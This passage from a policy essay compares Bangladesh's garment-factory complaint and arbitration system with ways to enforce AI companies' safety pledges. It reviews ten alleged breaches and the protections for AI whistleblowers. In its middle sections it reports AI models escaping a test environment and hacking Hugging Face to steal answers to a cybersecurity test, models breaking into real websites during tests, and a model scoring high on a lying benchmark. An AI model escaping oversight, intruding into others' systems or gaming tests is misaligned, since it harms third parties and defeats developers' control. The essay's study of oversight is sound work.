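Complaints can come by phone, email, post or through the website. The RSC first decides whether a complaint concerns safety and health, which it defines broadly to include sexual harassment, forced overtime and refused maternity leave as well as faulty wiring and boilers. Ordinary wage disputes don't count, and the RSC forwards them to the factory, its brands and the relevant unions without investigating them.

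If the complaint is about safety, a specialist asks the worker for details and evidence, usually by phone or message. An investigator may then visit the factory unannounced, tour it and check its documents. The RSC calls this process inquisitorial, meaning that its own staff gather the evidence, which is not how the UK medicines code works.

After the visit, the RSC tells the factory, the brands and the union what the worker alleged, what the investigator found, and what the factory must do and by when. A specialist checks that the factory has done so. If the factory disputes the allegation, the RSC may investigate again or hold a hearing, and the worker can send a representative instead of facing her managers. If the two sides still can't agree, the RSC issues a decision that binds both.

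The RSC treats many things as non-cooperation, including closing off part of the factory, withholding documents, pressing an investigator for confidential information, ignoring two reminders, and telling an investigator "We are paying your salary". A factory that obstructs the process or doesn't provide the remedy goes through three stages of warnings. After that, the brands must stop buying from it, and Bangladesh's two manufacturers' associations withhold documents it needs to import materials duty-free.

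These warnings also go to factories that are slow with repairs. The RSC's *Monthly Report November 2025* (2026) records 341 of 1,881 covered factories at the first or second stage, and three that reached the third stage that month.

The right to enter a factory depends on the brands' support. The International Accord's *Steering Committee Quarterly Meeting Minutes* (2025) record that factories in Pakistan were refusing to admit staff who came unannounced to investigate complaints. The committee decided to ask the brands to tell their suppliers that investigators had the right to enter unannounced.

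Under rules like these, an investigator could have asked on the spot to see the scheduling records at Tarn, the invented AI developer, and a refusal would itself have been an offence. The engineer at Tarn would therefore not have needed copies.

### A written ban on retaliation

Factories may not punish workers for complaining to the RSC. The ban applies even if the complaint turns out not to concern safety, so workers don't need to be sure that a problem counts as a safety issue before they report it.

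A worker who loses her job for complaining can file a second complaint about the dismissal. The RSC then treats her lost pay as a safety matter, although it does not normally hear pay disputes. The International Accord's *Expansion of the Worker Complaints Mechanism in Bangladesh* (2025) lists reinstatement among the remedies workers have obtained. A factory that refused to reinstate her could lose its customers.

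The Accord's protection against retaliation is much stronger than a company's own promise not to retaliate, which some AI developers have made, because an outside body can investigate a dismissal and order a remedy. But the remedy comes only after the worker has been punished, and someone who cannot afford several weeks without wages may not want to rely on it.

Confidentiality is meant to prevent the punishment, but it works better for some complaints than for others. Anyone on the factory floor could have reported a locked fire exit, but if a woman complains that she has not received her maternity pay, the factory has to know who she is in order to pay her.

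### What happens to the complaints

From August 2014 to November 2025, the Accord and then the RSC received 13,212 complaints in Bangladesh. Only 4,296 concerned safety and health, and staff had closed 3,775 of these.

A closed complaint is not necessarily a resolved one. The November report and the RSC's *Monthly Report August 2025* (2025) show how the RSC closed safety complaints in each of those months:

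| Outcome | August 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved | 42 | 41 |
| Withdrawn | 15 | 12 |
| Disengaged | 1 | 10 |
| Not sustained | 1 | 5 |
| Passed to another RSC department | 6 | 1 |
| Factory not covered | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 65 | 70 |

The RSC resolved about 61 per cent of these 135 complaints and found only six unsupported. Workers withdrew 27, or a fifth. Some may have settled with the factory, and others may have given up or come under pressure. The totals don't separate these cases, though withdrawals under pressure would be the best evidence that the ban on retaliation was failing.

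In April 2026 IndustriALL said more than 1,831 complaints had been successfully resolved. If that figure covers the same safety complaints, it is roughly half of those closed.

The RSC's backlog of open safety complaints also grew, from 350 at the end of August 2025 to 521 at the end of November. The RSC received 255 new complaints in November, three times as many as in August. Part of the increase may be due to an earthquake on 21 November, after which workers at several factories were hurt in the rush to get out.

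Workers have complained about refused maternity benefits and sick leave, violence, forced overtime, injuries and deaths. Besides reinstatement, they or their families have obtained maternity payments, disciplinary action against other staff, and compensation for injuries and deaths at work. Under its procedure, the RSC must publish a short account of each closed complaint and its outcome, without identifying the complainant.

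Inspectors find far more problems than workers report. By 30 June 2026 they had recorded 156,325 safety problems at 1,773 factories in Bangladesh, according to the International Accord's *Remediation Progress Rate Report* (2026). Factories reported correcting 88 per cent of these problems, but the RSC had verified only 81 per cent as corrected, so engineers had yet to confirm about 11,000 of the reported corrections.

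Complaints can reveal problems that inspections miss. A machinist can't tell whether a column is strong enough to hold up the floor above, but an engineer checking the column is unlikely to learn that a supervisor hits people. Similarly, an AI developer's auditors might find a missing test in the records but miss the manager who told staff to stop testing once the results looked good.

### Two fashion brands in arbitration

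Workers' complaints are against factories. If a brand breaks its promises, the unions can take it to arbitration, a private process that ends in a binding decision. Unlike the Fawcett Society at IPSO, IndustriALL and UNI don't have to show whom they represent, because they signed the contract. Individual workers can't bring such a case because they didn't sign it.

The two federations brought the first known cases in 2016, against two global fashion brands. The Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague administered both. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *PCA allows complaints to proceed against 2 fashion brands*, the unions alleged that the brands had failed to make their suppliers improve their factories by the mandatory deadlines.

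The brands argued that the tribunal should not hear the cases. Article 5 of the 2013 Accord required the steering committee to consider a dispute before either side could go to arbitration. In September 2017 the three arbitrators ruled that the unions had met the conditions of Article 5 and that their claims were admissible. *A Model for Business and Human Rights through International Arbitration* (Desierto, 2017) describes this as the first publicly available decision from the Accord's arbitration process.

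The unions did not need a majority on the steering committee to go to arbitration. This mattered because brands and unions have equal numbers on the committee, so the brands' representatives could otherwise have blocked every case.

The arbitrators also had to decide how much to make public. *The Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations* (Levine and Ambast, 2020) explains that the arbitration clause did not address some key issues, and that transparency was one of the main procedural difficulties. As a compromise, the Permanent Court of Arbitration published the main orders and named the unions but kept the brands' names secret. Even its *Termination Order* (2018), which closed one of the cases in July 2018, leaves the brand's name blank.

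Both cases ended in settlements. The unions announced in January 2018 that one brand would pay $2.3 million, with $2 million going to repairs at more than 150 factories and $300,000 to a union fund to support workers in supply chains. The terms of the other settlement remained confidential.

The repairs probably helped workers in those factories more than a ruling would have. But the settlements left other brands without a decision on how hard they must push a slow supplier, and shoppers never learned which two companies the unions had accused. A tribunal for AI safety pledges could avoid some of these problems by allowing settlements only if it published the company's name and what the company had agreed to do.

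### Factory owners on the board

IndustriALL says that legal challenges from factory owners threatened the Accord's ability to operate in Bangladesh. The Bangladeshi government also wanted local control of the work and argued that its own inspectors could take over. Unions and labour groups replied that the state inspectorate was not ready. The compromise was the RMG Sustainability Council (RSC), which took over the Accord's staff, equipment and functions in Bangladesh in 2020.

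A year before the change, the International Labor Rights Forum's *Calling for Remedy* (2019) found the complaints system independent and responsive. The report drew on complaint records and interviews with workers, and noted that the system worked together with independent inspectors.

The new board gave less reason to trust that independence. Apparel Resources reports that brands, unions and local business associations have equal representation on it. The associations represent the factory owners, so the respondents now help to govern the body that hears complaints against them. There is also a case for including the owners, because they have to carry out the repairs and can lose their orders, and the original Accord gave them no seat on its steering committee.

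Safety complaints averaged 17 a month under the Accord and 47 under the RSC, which doesn't suggest that workers lost trust after the handover. The comparison is imperfect, because many more workers have now attended the meetings that publicise the system, and some wage disputes counted as safety complaints for part of the pandemic.

The clearest test of the new board was a proposal to investigate complaints that were not about safety or health. These had made up two thirds of all complaints since 2014. In 2024 the RSC ran a pilot at 503 factories, covering matters such as wages, unfair contracts and freedom of association. Of 330 eligible complaints, it resolved 139 fully and 46 partly, and the parties settled another 12 elsewhere. The RSC passed the remaining 133 to the brands when the pilot ended.

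In November 2025 the International Accord announced that the RSC would expand the system from mid-month. The Bangladesh Garment Manufacturers and Exporters Association, which has seats on the RSC's board, asked its members not to respond to the RSC's letters about it, according to The Daily Star's *BGMEA asks members not to respond to RSC letter*. The association said the matter needed further review and that anything affecting how factories operate should be worked out with the industry.

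The board then required a detailed plan for a phased introduction. The RSC's *Minutes of BOD Meeting Dec 2025* (2026) mention concerns about capacity and duplication. The concerns had a basis, since the backlog of safety complaints had just grown by half in three months. But by February 2026 the expansion was on hold, and the RSC still had nobody to investigate workers' complaints about wages.

The steering committee had already argued about the RSC in September 2025. Its members proposed that the RSC's board discuss allegations of "undue influence and interference" and an undisclosed potential conflict of interest. The minutes give no details of either. Jochen Overmeyer, who represents brands, argued that the RSC was legally separate and that its own board should discuss how it was run. Atle Høie, a union representative, replied that if the RSC did not carry out the agreement, the committee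 should either force it to change or withdraw support.

The two sides also disagreed about inspections. Christina Hajagos-Clausen of IndustriALL wanted to spend spare money on more follow-up visits, to confirm repairs that factories said they had made. Felicity Tapsell, a brand representative, said that factory owners also complained of delays, but she thought the RSC already had enough engineers. The unions opposed the industry's proposal for an outside audit of how the RSC used its resources.

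### What the Accord's rules depend on

A tribunal for AI safety pledges could copy some of these rules more easily than others:

| Feature | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| Telephone hotline, confidential complaints, published outcomes | Trained staff and money |
| A representative who can attend a hearing in the worker's place | A union or another body that workers trust |
| Arbitration against a brand | Unions that have signed a binding contract |
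| Unannounced visits and checks on repairs | Inspectors, and brands that insist on access |
| An enforceable ban on retaliation | Investigators, and brands that will stop buying from the factory |

The last two would be the hardest to reproduce. A factory lets investigators in because the brands that buy from it require it to. The AI companies that signed the White House commitments made their promises to the public, and have no comparable buyers to cancel orders if they break them. Large corporate customers could fill that role if they agreed to stop buying from any developer that shut out an inspector or punished a complainant. Otherwise, the developers would have to sign a binding contract that gave the tribunal a right of entry and penalized them for breaking it.

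They would also need someone to sign that contract with. Unions have little presence at the leading AI developers, so an elected staff body might have to sign instead. Even if nobody ever complained, a developer bound by such a contract could no longer weaken its pledge without that body's consent.

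## How breaches of AI safety pledges came to light

Breaches of AI safety pledges have come to light through journalists and watchdog groups who read published documents, employees who talked to reporters, a company that had suffered a break-in, an outside evaluator, and a developer's own report. Nobody inspects AI developers the way the Accord's engineers inspect garment factories.

The ten cases below date from 2024 to 2026, and many are only allegations. A case counts as admitted if the company has conceded the facts, documented if public records establish them, and disputed if the facts or the meaning of the promise are unresolved, including when the company has not answered.

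### What employees told reporters

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems far more capable than people. It promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Ten months later, Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team had never received anything close to that.

About six anonymous sources who knew the team's work told Kahn that the team received far less than 20 per cent in the company's quarterly budgets, and that senior managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets. Jan Leike, who had co-led the team and had just resigned, wrote publicly that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Kahn's article cites no internal documents. OpenAI, which had just disbanded the team of about 25 people, did not respond to his request for comment.

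The promise was also vague. One source said that nobody had told the team whether it meant 20 per cent in each of the four years, 5 per cent a year, or 1 or 2 per cent for three years and the bulk in the fourth. On the last reading, OpenAI could not yet have broken its promise in May 2024, because more than three years remained. That defence was much less convincing after it disbanded the team, but whether OpenAI broke the promise is still disputed. This is the real case most similar to Tarn's, except that about six people talked about what had happened.

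In the second case, OpenAI squeezed the safety tests of its GPT-4o model into a single week before the launch in May 2024, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*, which summarises a Washington Post investigation. Three sources said the safety team had felt pressure to rush a new set of tests for catastrophic risks to meet the launch date. "We basically failed at the process," one source said. OpenAI had sent out invitations to the launch party before the testing began.

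OpenAI had promised the White House in 2023 that it would test its models, but rushed or poor tests could still satisfy that promise. A member of the team responsible for the tests told the Post that the team had completed all of them, though the approach was "just not the best way to do it". A spokeswoman said that the company "didn't cut corners". This is probably the weakest example of a breach among the ten, and it is disputed. A similar complaint came up a year later. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had cut testing time from months to days. The company suggested that this was not a fair description.

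Another insider, Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had resigned from OpenAI, told The New York Times in 2024 that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India before the two companies' joint safety board had approved it. Microsoft first said the test had not used GPT-4, then acknowledged that it had. The approval rule seems to have been an arrangement between the companies rather than a public promise, so the case is not one of the ten. It is still a good reason not to treat a company's first denial as final.

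Insiders do not always know enough to recognise a breach. One former OpenAI employee wrote to Obsolete that safety procedures were "very siloed", and added: "I could never really tell what we had promised, if we had done it". The Superalignment sources were better placed than most, because the promise was famous and concerned their own team. An engineer elsewhere in the company might see a colleague skip a test without knowing that the company had promised to run it. A tribunal could help, at very little cost, by keeping a public list of each company's current pledges.

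### What anyone could read

Obsolete reported in mid-April 2025 that Google had still not published a safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which many people considered the most capable model on the market. The week before, Fortune had reported that this broke commitments Google had made to the White House and at a 2024 summit in Seoul. The evidence was the missing report, which anyone could check for.

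A company can still argue about which models such a promise covers. In the same week, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report and said none was due because it was "not a frontier model". OpenAI had earlier released a research tool called Deep Research weeks before publishing its safety report, in which OpenAI did call Deep Research a frontier model.

The next four cases come from the Midas Project, the watchdog group that also challenged OpenAI over risk assessments in September 2026. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes them from the accuser's side.

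As part of the Seoul commitments, Elon Musk's company xAI promised to publish a safety framework by early 2025. The draft it published that February was mostly placeholders. A more complete version followed in August, six months after the deadline xAI had set itself. This breach is also documented, since anyone can compare the dates.

In its finished framework, xAI said that it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 per cent. The company said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher replies that the danger of losing control may be greater with models that carry out tasks on their own, as coding models often do. The case counts as disputed because xAI and Gallagher disagree about whether the limit applied, though nobody disputes the score.

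In its framework, Google promises new safety evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026 it updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model that spends longer on hard problems. The new version scored 84.6 per cent on a test of visual reasoning puzzles, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked for the new evaluations, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on the older model and that the existing evaluations applied. The spokesperson later added that Google had done further evaluations, and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch.

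A week after the Deep Think update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that the update had been running on this new model, and that people had therefore used it for seven days before Google published its evaluations. This is plausible, but it is based on release dates and scores, and the case is disputed.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires special safeguards for models with "high" cyber capability, in case a model deceives people or sabotages safety research. In the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026, OpenAI wrote that it was treating a model as high in this category for the first time, "activating the associated safeguards". The Midas Project objected that the safeguards against deception and sabotage were apparently not in place. Gallagher adds that OpenAI concedes on page 29 of the system card that the measures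 may not appear to meet the framework's standard.

*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI called the wording of its framework "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require these safeguards only for a model that could also work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not do this, though it had no definitive way to measure the ability and relied on indirect tests and its own experts' judgment. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and did not find them ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should in any case have clarified the rule before releasing the model.

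This dispute could have legal consequences because California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the possible violation "especially embarrassing" because the law lets companies choose their own safety plans. The state attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

The Midas Project needed no leaks for any of this. But in the cases about Deep Think and GPT-5.3-Codex, each company's defence depended partly on internal work that the group could not check.

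### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed that unknown AI models had hacked into its network. OpenAI then announced that two of its models, one of them unreleased, had broken in to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue*, the models had escaped OpenAI's test environment for a second time, and its staff did not realise this until Hugging Face's disclosure.

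OpenAI has admitted the incident. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has*, Nolan (2026) asked several specialists whether OpenAI had also broken a pledge. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a "critical" level above "high". A model can reach it by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal and no human help. OpenAI says it will "halt further development" if a model reaches that level, until it has specified adequate safeguards.

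Calvin and Johnston both thought the models appeared to have reached the threshold. Johnston conceded that OpenAI had some grounds to dispute this, because another way of reaching the threshold requires a model to find unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and the flaws the models used might not have been severe enough. OpenAI didn't answer Nolan's questions about the threshold, but said it was reviewing the incident with external advisers and would publish a technical report.

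The incident also reopened the argument about GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had said in February that the extra safeguards were unnecessary because that model could not work on its own for long. The models that attacked Hugging Face reportedly worked on their own for days, so Johnston asked where the safeguards were now.

Hugging Face could not have made the allegation by itself. It knew that someone had broken in, but not that the intruders were OpenAI's models, and it had no particular reason to study OpenAI's framework. The allegation depended on Hugging Face reporting the break-in, OpenAI identifying its models, and campaigners comparing the facts with the pledge. Few broken pledges would leave such obvious traces on another company's computers. For example, if OpenAI had skipped a safeguard without incident, Hugging Face would have had no break-in to report.

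### An evaluator with access to Anthropic

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, saw much more of a developer's internal evidence than the Midas Project could. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training metrics and interviews with researchers from August to October 2026. METR also read the private version of the risk report Anthropic published in August.

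The two versions gave different impressions of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In the public version, Anthropic said the research was significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said an overall factor above two seemed "plausible". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

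The difference matters because Anthropic's policy has a threshold at two. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) treats AI research as dramatically accelerated if two conditions hold:

- Anthropic observes or expects progress in AI capabilities at double the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed much to the research.
- It is plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the increase, so that further acceleration seems likely.

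METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models in July were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The next day, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, went further in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), concluding that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold by then. Anthropic had just told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed.

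None of this clearly shows a broken promise. In the policy, Anthropic says only that it "intends" its risk reports to be direct, candid and informative, and the public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate. Anthropic commits more firmly to a full outside review if a heavily redacted report covers a model that has crossed the research threshold. METR may have shown that Anthropic should have concluded earlier that the model had crossed it, but the commitment applies only if Anthropic itself reaches that conclusion.

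Anthropic mostly did not contest the findings. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for carrying out the policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, though he found it hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the work. The case is best described as disputed, and more as a failure of candour than as a breach.

METR depended on Anthropic's cooperation. It could state its main conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and could show rivals how to go faster. METR had earlier reviewed a different section of the August report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication of that review, according to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's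 Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Anthropic redacted nothing in it, but an evaluator working on those terms can reveal an embarrassing fact only if the company allows it.

### What Anthropic reported about itself

The same August report contains the clearest admission of the ten. Anthropic uses automatic filters to stop its models from helping anyone build biological weapons. For eleven months, until April 2026, these filters did not run on conversations in which contractors helped train and test the models. About 50,000 people had this unfiltered access and produced some 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

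A setting intended only for internal use had switched off the blocking and logging, so nobody could learn of suspicious conversations without reviewing the transcripts. Anthropic later had one of its models read every message people had sent. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high-risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from exercises in which people deliberately tried to get harmful answers, and 62 came from other use. Staff read the 62, plus 30 from the exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

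GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the policy of February 2026 commits Anthropic to maintain a package of protections, including the filters, whatever its competitors do. Anthropic admits that the filters were off for contractors during roughly the first two months of that policy, which looks like a breach. It could argue that contractors were a permitted exception, because the current version of the policy mentions exemptions for trusted users. That would be hard to argue, because Anthropic concedes in the report that many of the firms supplying the contractors did not screen them well enough to stop even the less capable attackers it plans for.

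Anthropic also corrected its February report, which had left out the contractors' platforms. It had described the risk from its models that month as very low, and now called it low. *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi's commentary on the August report, credits the company with disclosing alarming things that it did not have to. The policy promises an account of noteworthy lapses in safeguards, so at least some disclosure was arguably due. But nobody outside the company seems to have known about the filters, so Anthropic could probably have said nothing.

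However, events outside a company often prompt its self-reports. In April 2026 an outsider tipped off Anthropic that a few contractors were using its models without permission, including one of its most capable, again without the biological filters. Anthropic ended the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, but it had been open for several weeks. In another case, thezvi notes, Anthropic discovered that its models had had unintended internet access during cybersecurity tests and had broken into real websites three times. It found this in a review it began only after OpenAI's incident.

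The August report was also incomplete. Anthropic had one of its models, Claude Mythos 5, compare a draft with the company's internal documents and messages, and published the resulting review. According to the review, Anthropic had completely redacted one of the most informative incidents about how its models behave, when it could have published a version without the sensitive details.

### Who revealed what

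The table groups the ten cases by who first brought the facts to light.

| Revealed by | Case | Type of promise | Main evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insiders, through the press | OpenAI: 20% of computing power | Resources | Interviews and a former team leader's posts | Disputed |
| Insiders, through the press | OpenAI: GPT-4o tests | Testing | Interviews | Disputed |
| Press | Google: Gemini 2.5 Pro | Disclosure | The missing safety report | Documented |
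| Watchdog group | xAI: late framework | Disclosure | Publication dates | Documented |
| Watchdog group | xAI: Grok Code Fast 1 | Limit on release | A test score | Disputed |
| Watchdog group | Google: Deep Think | Testing | Test scores and release dates | Disputed |
| Watchdog group | OpenAI: GPT-5.3-Codex | Safeguards | The framework and the system card | Disputed |
| Affected company | OpenAI: Hugging Face | Halt to development | The break-in and OpenAI's account of it | Incident admitted, breach disputed |
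| Evaluator | Anthropic: speed of research | Candour | The private report and internal data | Disputed, probably no breach |
| The company itself | Anthropic: missing filters | Safeguards | Its own review of transcripts | Admitted |

Both documented cases concern promises to publish something by a certain time. Insiders revealed the only case about resources, as one would expect, since nobody else could see the budgets. Promises about safeguards are harder to classify. OpenAI's own system card gave the Midas Project grounds for a complaint, but no published document could have revealed that Anthropic's filters were off.

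Outsiders also raised concerns sooner. The Midas Project made its allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex within about a week of the model's release, whereas the public learned about the computing power after ten months, and about the filters roughly fifteen months after the problem began.

In at least five of the disputed cases, part of the disagreement was over what the promise meant. OpenAI never explained how to calculate the 20 per cent it had promised, and xAI never said in advance that its limit on lying excluded coding models. Someone with authority to interpret the promises would have had to decide these points, since more witnesses would not have settled them.

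### How far the sample can be trusted

These ten cases cannot show how common breaches are or which route reveals the most. They were chosen to include rare routes, so the one self-report among them does not mean that companies report a tenth of their breaches.

The most serious problem is that breaches nobody discovered are missing. Anthropic said that finding the gap in its filters made it more likely that it had similar problems it didn't know about. Companies may also have discovered breaches and kept them private. Anthropic's policy lets employees report violations anonymously and requires regular updates to the board, but says only that the company "may" tell the public about serious ones. Anthropic could therefore confirm and correct a breach reported by an employee without anyone outside the company hearing of it.

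Some breaches might never be apparent, even to employees. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", as Gallagher reports. Karnofsky did not believe Anthropic had made unreasonable judgments. But if a company did give in to that pressure, its records would contain a completed test and a reassuring conclusion. To recognize the breach, an employee would have to disagree with the conclusion, not just notice a missing document.

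Press coverage probably makes insiders look more important than they are. A researcher who resigns over safety makes a better story than a late model card, and reporters look for people who can describe what happened inside the company. The number of sources can also mislead. Kahn's six sources all knew the work of one team, so they may have shared the same information and grievance. They stayed anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or shares, so readers can't easily judge how independent they were.

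Insiders are hard to separate from outsiders. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, noticed in April 2025 that the company had dropped a promise to test versions of its models that had extra training in risky subjects. He was reading a public document, but his years at the company presumably helped him see what was missing.

OpenAI accounts for four of the ten cases, including both that came from insiders. It may have broken more promises than its competitors, but its many public departures and the heavy attention it gets could also explain the count. *New 'OpenAI Files' report sheds light on deep leadership concerns* (Nolan, 2025) describes a long dossier on the company by two watchdogs, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project. Much of it came from earlier press reports, legal complaints and social media posts. Such attention tends to build on itself, since each article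 gives the next researcher somewhere to start. The list contains no case against Meta, but that is weak evidence that Meta keeps its promises, because a company can also avoid breaches by promising little.

The Midas Project is also a source of bias. It found four of the ten cases, so the sample partly reflects what one small organisation had time to read. Gallagher uses the cases to argue that companies should not write their own safety standards, which gives the group a reason to make the cases look as bad as possible. However, the documents it cites are public, so others can check them.

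Companies can also rewrite a pledge before anyone can accuse them of breaking it. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its central commitment to pause development if it could not meet its own safety standards. Its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make them. It now covers only AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. In the August report, Anthropic said that its models might give such people significant help but did not meet the new threshold, so there might have been an eleventh case under the old wording.

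## What AI employees risk by reporting, and what protects them

Kahn's sources on OpenAI's computing budgets had good reason to stay anonymous. Even if a tribunal let every insider complain, few might do so, because the law mostly protects people who report elsewhere. A safety employee in California has fairly strong protection if she takes evidence that her company broke its safety framework to the state attorney general, but would have almost none if she took it to a private tribunal.

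### What an employee stands to lose

Most employees in California work "at will", so a company can dismiss them without giving a reason, as long as the real reason isn't one the law forbids. The real reason is often hard to prove. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) describe a safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. OpenAI said the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders, and probably most of her former colleagues, can't tell who is right.

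AI developers pay their staff partly in equity, and an employee's shares may be worth more than the job. Employees of a private company can usually sell their shares only when the company allows it, so they may depend on its goodwill long after they leave.

The company can also sue the employee for breaching a confidentiality agreement or stealing trade secrets. Even if the company loses, the employee will have needed a lawyer.

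Anonymity reduces these risks only if enough people could have known the reported fact. If Tarn, the invented developer, can see from its access log that only two people looked up the annual totals, leaving the engineer's name off her complaint will hardly protect her. A tribunal could help by asking every member company for the same records at the same time, so Tarn could not tell whether an employee had complained.

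### OpenAI's exit agreements and the "right to warn"

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. Those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, the researcher who later spoke about Microsoft's test of GPT-4, refused to sign, although he risked losing nearly $2 million. After Vox reported the terms, OpenAI said it would not cancel anyone's earned equity, and it released most former employees from the promise.

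In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". About half signed anonymously, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). The signatories asked AI companies not to punish people who publicly shared confidential information about risks "after other processes have failed", and to let people raise concerns anonymously with the company's board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. A tribunal for safety pledges could be that organisation.

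Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) complained that the signatories offered few specifics, but noted that confidentiality agreements might be the reason. Whistleblower law offered them little help because, as Sayidali and colleagues explain, it generally protects people who report violations of the law, and the risks that worried the signatories were not yet illegal.

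OpenAI set up an anonymous hotline for employees. The larger change came in 2025, when California made it illegal for a large developer to break its own safety framework. An employee who reports such a breach to the authorities is now reporting a violation of the law.

### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, the evaluator that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently.

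OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures. A week later they published a four-page letter in reply. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, sets out their accounts, which differ from one another:

- Korbak said that OpenAI told him, but did not put in writing, that it was dismissing him for the way he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job.
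- Wang said that OpenAI accused her of opening an executive's email. According to her, the company had given her access for recruiting, and when she no longer needed it she asked the IT department to remove it, which it never did.
- Balesni believed that OpenAI had dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. He had been working with other companies on commitments to keep advanced models possible to monitor, and the letter said he had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

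The three also denied telling The Information about concerns that OpenAI's Astra model was hard to monitor.

OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct and several clear violations of its rules on handling information. It did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face investigation. It said publicly that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, which a company would have good reason to guard.

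The public evidence does not settle the dispute. Korbak's role permitted him to talk to METR, but not necessarily to give it anything he liked. OpenAI may have had a sound case against each of the three, but it hasn't published the details. Employees who remain at OpenAI know that contact with an outside evaluator may have led to a colleague's dismissal, but not what kind of contact to avoid. The three feared that this uncertainty would discourage others from speaking, and that OpenAI might use the dismissals to limit outside evaluators' access.

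OpenAI had faced a similar dispute in April 2024, when it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on its Superalignment team, reportedly for leaking. He said he had sent three outside researchers a document on safety and security for comment, after removing what he thought was sensitive.

A tribunal could reduce such disputes by specifying in advance what employees may send it. It could also require companies to give written reasons for dismissing anyone who had been in contact with the tribunal.

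### California's SB 53

The main American protection for AI insiders is California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which took effect in January 2026. Its whistleblower rules protect only "covered employees", those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, deaths or injuries after a company loses control of a model, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer.

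A covered employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk or that the developer has violated the law's transparency rules. A catastrophic risk must involve a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

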